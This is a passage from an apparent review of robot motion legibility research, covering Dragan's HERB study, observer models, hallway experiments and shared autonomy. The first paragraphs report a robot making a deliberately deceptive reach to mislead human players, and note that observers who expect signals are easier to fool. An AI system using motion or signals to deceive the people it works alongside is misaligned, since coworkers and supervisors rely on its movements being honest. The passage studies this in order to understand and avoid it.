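In the three-cup example, a signal-aware observer is even easier to deceive than a literal one. If the robot bends right on its way to the left cup, the literal observer gives the left cup a 10% chance and the signal-aware observer gives it only 2%. A person who knows that a robot signals finds its signals more convincing, so they also have to consider whether the robot is honest.

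Dragan tested how deception affects people's opinion of a robot by having 12 people play a game against one called HERB. Players had to guess which of two bottles HERB was reaching for and grab it first. HERB reached directly in two practice rounds and then made a deceptive reach in the real game. Afterward, people rated it as a better adversary but trusted it less (p < 0.01). No comparison group played the real game with a direct reach, so part of the change could have come from playing the real game rather than from the deception.

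Only seven of the 12 thought the robot had deceived them on purpose. Two thought a programmer had designed the movement by hand, and three attributed it to how the arm worked, for example that it "had to stretch its arm out". A person who explains a misleading movement in one of these ways may go on trusting the robot. Some people in the tea experiment made the opposite mistake and thought randomly planned motion was a trick. Dragan points out that a robot able to measure how deceptive its motion looks could use that measurement to avoid misleading people by accident.

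The game included only one deceptive reach. If a robot deceived people repeatedly, they would start to allow for it, and the robot would have to allow for that in turn. Dragan had only begun to study this problem of each side reasoning about the other. Coworkers can avoid it only while they have good reason to believe that the robot's movements are meant to be understood.

### Replacing the person's modeling or adding to the robot's

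The evidence supports the view that legibility replaces modeling by the person when the question is narrow, such as which cup the robot is reaching for or which side it will pass on. In the hallway study, even people busy with a phone walked more smoothly past a robot that showed early which side it would take, though this may be partly because the robot moved out of their way.

Fisac and colleagues expect that fluent collaboration will eventually need robots that both act legibly and infer what people are going to do. They note that people have had serious and sometimes fatal accidents with automated systems, often because the operator was wrong about what the system was about to do. Legible behavior can reduce such misunderstandings. But if the robot only makes its own plan clear, the person has to do all the adapting, even when it would be easier for the robot to change.

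The tea experiment could not compare these views, because Dragan and colleagues designed the task so that the person responded to the robot but the robot never responded to the person. The hallway experiments come closer to comparing them. People rated the robot as more competent when it took account of which side they preferred than when it clearly signaled a side chosen at random. This favors the complementary view, at least when either party can give way.

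Adapting to a person's plans while also showing the robot's own goal is harder than doing either alone, because when the robot replans, what the person correctly inferred about its goal can become wrong. The robot therefore has to decide when to stop adapting and commit to a goal. A robot that can't reliably guess people's plans may do better to choose a sensible goal, show it clearly and stick to it.

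Shared autonomy needs both kinds of modeling. In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, the robot's motion shows its guess about the person's goal, and the amount of control it takes shows how confident it is. The person then has to work out what the robot believes their goal is. In one respect this is easier than working out which cup an arm is reaching for, though it seems to take deeper reasoning, because the person already knows their goal and only has to notice whether the robot has guessed it.

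A supervisor has no such advantage when a robot chooses its own goals. The supervisor may recognize the robot's goal immediately but still not know whether it can do the job or has a good reason for doing it. To judge that, they need to know how the robot has performed before and in what conditions it tends to fail.
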